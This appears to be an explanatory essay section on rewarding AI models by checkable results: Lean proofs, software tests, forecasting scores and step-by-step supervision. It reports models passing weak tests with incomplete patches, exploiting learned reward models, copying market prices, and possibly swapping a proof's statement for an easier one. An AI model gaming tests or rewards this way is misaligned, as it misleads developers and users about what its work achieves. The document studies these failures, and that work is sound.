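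Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof that a computer can check step by step. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a proof in Lean, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. One solution constructs a "non-sofic group", an algebraic object whose existence had been an open question for 27 years. Anyone can rerun the check and get the same result, without relying on a reader's opinion or knowing how OpenAI trained the system that found the proof.

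As mvidmar explains in the newsletter *The AI Architect*, Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement somebody gave it. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "some" instead of "every". Lean will accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a proof. A person still has to check that the statement means what was intended, but it is usually far shorter than its proof. For the same reason, a developer who uses Lean to reward a model needs to make sure that the model can't change the statement to an easier one.

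### Code that passes its tests

A programmer who fixes a bug usually adds tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its behaviour with what the programmer expects. AI developers collect these fixes and their tests from public software projects. They give a model the description of the bug, have it write a fix (a "patch"), and run the tests. They use the results to score models on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of 500 such tasks, and use results from similar collections as rewards in training.

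METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They were not told which patches came from a model.

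The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR counted that rate as 100% when it scored the models. Even then, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches didn't fix the bug, some broke other parts of the program, and some worked but were badly written. More tests might have caught the first two kinds, but it's hard to test whether the next programmer will be able to follow the code.

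A maintainer's decision is also an expert's opinion, and these opinions vary enough that maintainers turned down 32% of the human patches that had already been accepted. The study probably made the models look worse because they couldn't revise a patch after criticism, as a person would, and because newer models may write better code. But METR got nearly the same result when it asked only whether a patch was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

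Weak tests account for part of the gap. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to strengthen them. A language model takes the correct patch and a version with a deliberate mistake, then writes tests that the first passes and the second fails. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), which reviews this work, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about one in five.

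Some of those patches may have been correct, because a test can also be too strict. SWE-ABS first had to remove or rewrite new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they depended on details of one patch. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) found signs of the same problem in the original tests. On tasks whose tests it flagged as too strict, 90% of the failing patches failed only the tests for the requested change and broke nothing else, compared with 51% on tasks without a flag.

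A newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, has both problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the collection's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, and others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the collection. It may have passed them with incomplete fixes, or by guessing or remembering details that the tasks didn't mention.

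Tests that are too weak or too strict do more harm when they are used as a reward. If a weak test accepts a program that handles only the tested inputs, training will make such programs more common, as it did with the programs that satisfied evaluators' two simplest tests. If a strict test accepts only a patch that uses the same function names as the original programmer's, training rewards the model for reproducing what that programmer wrote, so the model is again learning from an expert's writing instead of from results.

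Finding good tests is therefore a large part of the work of training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) first applied the usual requirement that a task's tests fail before the human fix and pass after it. About 85% of the candidate tasks met this requirement, but only 42% of those passed a further check that the tests matched the task. In one source of tasks, where each task had a single test, the most common fault was a test that was too loose. In another, where tasks had several tests, the tests were too strict slightly more often than too loose.

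Repairing tests by hand is slow. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging possible faults in the collection. They set aside 73 tasks whose tests or other machinery needed fixing, and rewrote instructions that had left out something a test required. They accepted a new instruction only after a second engineer, who had never seen the original fix, used it to write a patch that passed the hidden tests. This checks that a competent person can pass without copying the original fix, but it can't reveal faults that the tests don't cover.

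### Forecasts that resolve later

Forecasting questions have clear results, such as whether a central bank cut interest rates in September, but the results arrive late and the events can't be repeated. Developers can avoid the wait by training on questions whose answers are already known. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes the basic method. The developer picks a past date, gives the model only information available by then, asks for a probability, and scores it against what happened. The paper reports that this training made the models' forecasts much more accurate. The answer to a forecasting question becomes known whatever anyone decides beforehand, unlike the result of a heart attack test, which is known only if someone orders the test.

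Many developers score probability forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The errors given earlier for predicting the winners of Go games are on the same scale.

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. The expected scores are

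for a forecast of 70%: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

for a forecast of 100%: 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (1 − 0)² = 0.30.

In general, if the true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the score were simply the absolute difference between *p* and the outcome *o*, and the true probability were 70%, the expected score would be 0.42 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. Lower scores are better, so training on that rule would produce a model that always forecasts 0% or 100%.

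An honest forecast scores best only on average. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 90% will beat a forecast of 70% on every day that it rains, which is most days. A test would need about 165 such questions to have an 80% chance of telling the two forecasters apart, by the same kind of calculation as for the Kenyan trial. A model in training gets the same noisy feedback, so it also needs many questions.

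### How answers leak into forecasting tests

Training a model to forecast on past questions works only if it doesn't already have the answers. A language model trained on news up to June may have learned the result of an April election, even if the developer believes that its training data ends in March. Web searches can also leak answers, because a page dated before an event may have been updated afterwards. Rewarding correct forecasts makes leaks worse, because training will favour searches that tend to find the answer.

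*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, describes one system whose developers estimated that 1.65% of its search results leaked information. If the system read 20 results per question and the leaks were independent, more than a quarter of its questions would include at least one leak. The system had a Brier score of 0.108, slightly better than the 0.111 for superforecasters, people selected for their exceptionally accurate past predictions. If a leaked answer cut a question's score from 0.25 to 0, leaks on one question in 80 would account for the whole difference.

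Developers can filter the searches. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used several layers of filters while training a small model on more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model chose its own searches and earned a reward based on the Brier score. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, and Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model from 2025, scored 0.256. A difference of 0.002 on so few questions is a tie, but the small model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

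The surest way to keep answers from leaking to a model is to ask it about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a system that collects a model's forecasts every day, waits for the answers and then updates the model. But the developer has to wait, and a model trained on questions that are resolved quickly gets little practice on questions about the next decade.

### AI forecasters compared with people

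In 2025, ordinary language models were already better at forecasting than the general public, but still clearly worse than the best human forecasters. On ForecastBench, a test that continually adds new questions, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In November, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that a system built specially for forecasting had achieved results statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on the same test.

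By July 2026, several systems had likely matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction sites.

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The institute can compare them with current systems only by statistical extrapolation, which it warns becomes less reliable with time.

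*Not So Fast* also suggests that the systems may be copying. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A market price is the combined opinion of the people betting, so a model that repeats it is once again copying human judgement, this time because copying scores well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any forecaster had done better than the price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench clearly had, including the superforecasters. These questions are therefore poor evidence that either the AI systems or the human forecasters have knowledge the market lacks.

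On Metaculus, a forecasting site, professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every AI system.

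de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a similar change of mind. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought that language models couldn't compete with the best people, and now considers them close, though he also works with a company that makes AI forecasters. On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems and the best people now seem about equally accurate. But the comparison doesn't show how much of this came from training on results. The leading systems also search for news, combine several models and adjust the final probabilities. Cassi AI's system does the first two.

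### Rewarding results or reasoning steps

A reward based only on the result marks all 20 lines of a solution as bad if there is a mistake in line 13, and marks two mistakes as good if they cancel out. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) explains that judging each line separately, which researchers call process supervision, would avoid both problems. It would also help with hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, there is an 85% chance that 16 attempts will all fail, and the model then learns nothing from training on results, even if some attempts were nearly right.

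*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) is the best-known evidence for judging steps. It compared reward models trained on labels for each step of a mathematics solution with reward models trained on labels for the whole solution. For each problem, a reward model picked the solution it scored highest out of 500. The models trained on step labels picked correct solutions more often, whatever the amount of training data.

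This comparison has two limitations. The step labels came from a larger reward model, not directly from people. The reward models were also used only to choose among finished solutions, not to train another model. A model starts to find and exploit a reward model's weaknesses when it is trained to raise that reward model's scores.

DeepSeek avoided learned judges, whether they scored steps or whole answers, because it found that models exploited them during large-scale training. R1-Zero's progress shows that a model can learn to reason well without step labels, but DeepSeek's paper has no matching run with good step labels, so it doesn't show that they would have been worse. According to *VeriGate* (2026), rewards for results are reliable if the check is sound but give little guidance, while rewards for steps give more guidance but come from a model that can be biased or exploited.

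The dispute is partly about who can label the steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as getting reliable labels without having people annotate everything. Some methods get them from results instead. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reads a solution, reasons about it and predicts whether the final result is right. Training rewards only this prediction, but the model also gets better at finding the faulty step, because that helps it predict the result. AlphaGo Zero's search similarly gave every move its own training target, based on where the move seemed to lead rather than on a professional's opinion of it.

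A reward for results alone also leaves the model free to use methods that people don't want. R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English in one solution, which made its reasoning hard to read. When DeepSeek trained the successor, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly lowered performance. R1-Zero also scored only 24.7% on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of which replies people would prefer. R1, which also trained on readable examples and predicted preferences, scored 87.6% and did about as well as R1-Zero on the AIME. DeepSeek used the predicted preferences only in the last 400 steps of training, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

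People who judge each step can ask for reasoning they understand, but they will also mark down good steps they don't recognise. If professionals had graded AlphaGo Zero's moves, they might well have penalised corner variations nobody had played before, which would have pushed the program back towards human play during training. Lean avoids this by checking every step of a proof against fixed rules, so an unfamiliar step passes if it is valid. There are no such rules for checking a doctor's reasoning about a lung nodule, so anyone who grades it step by step is writing another expert description.
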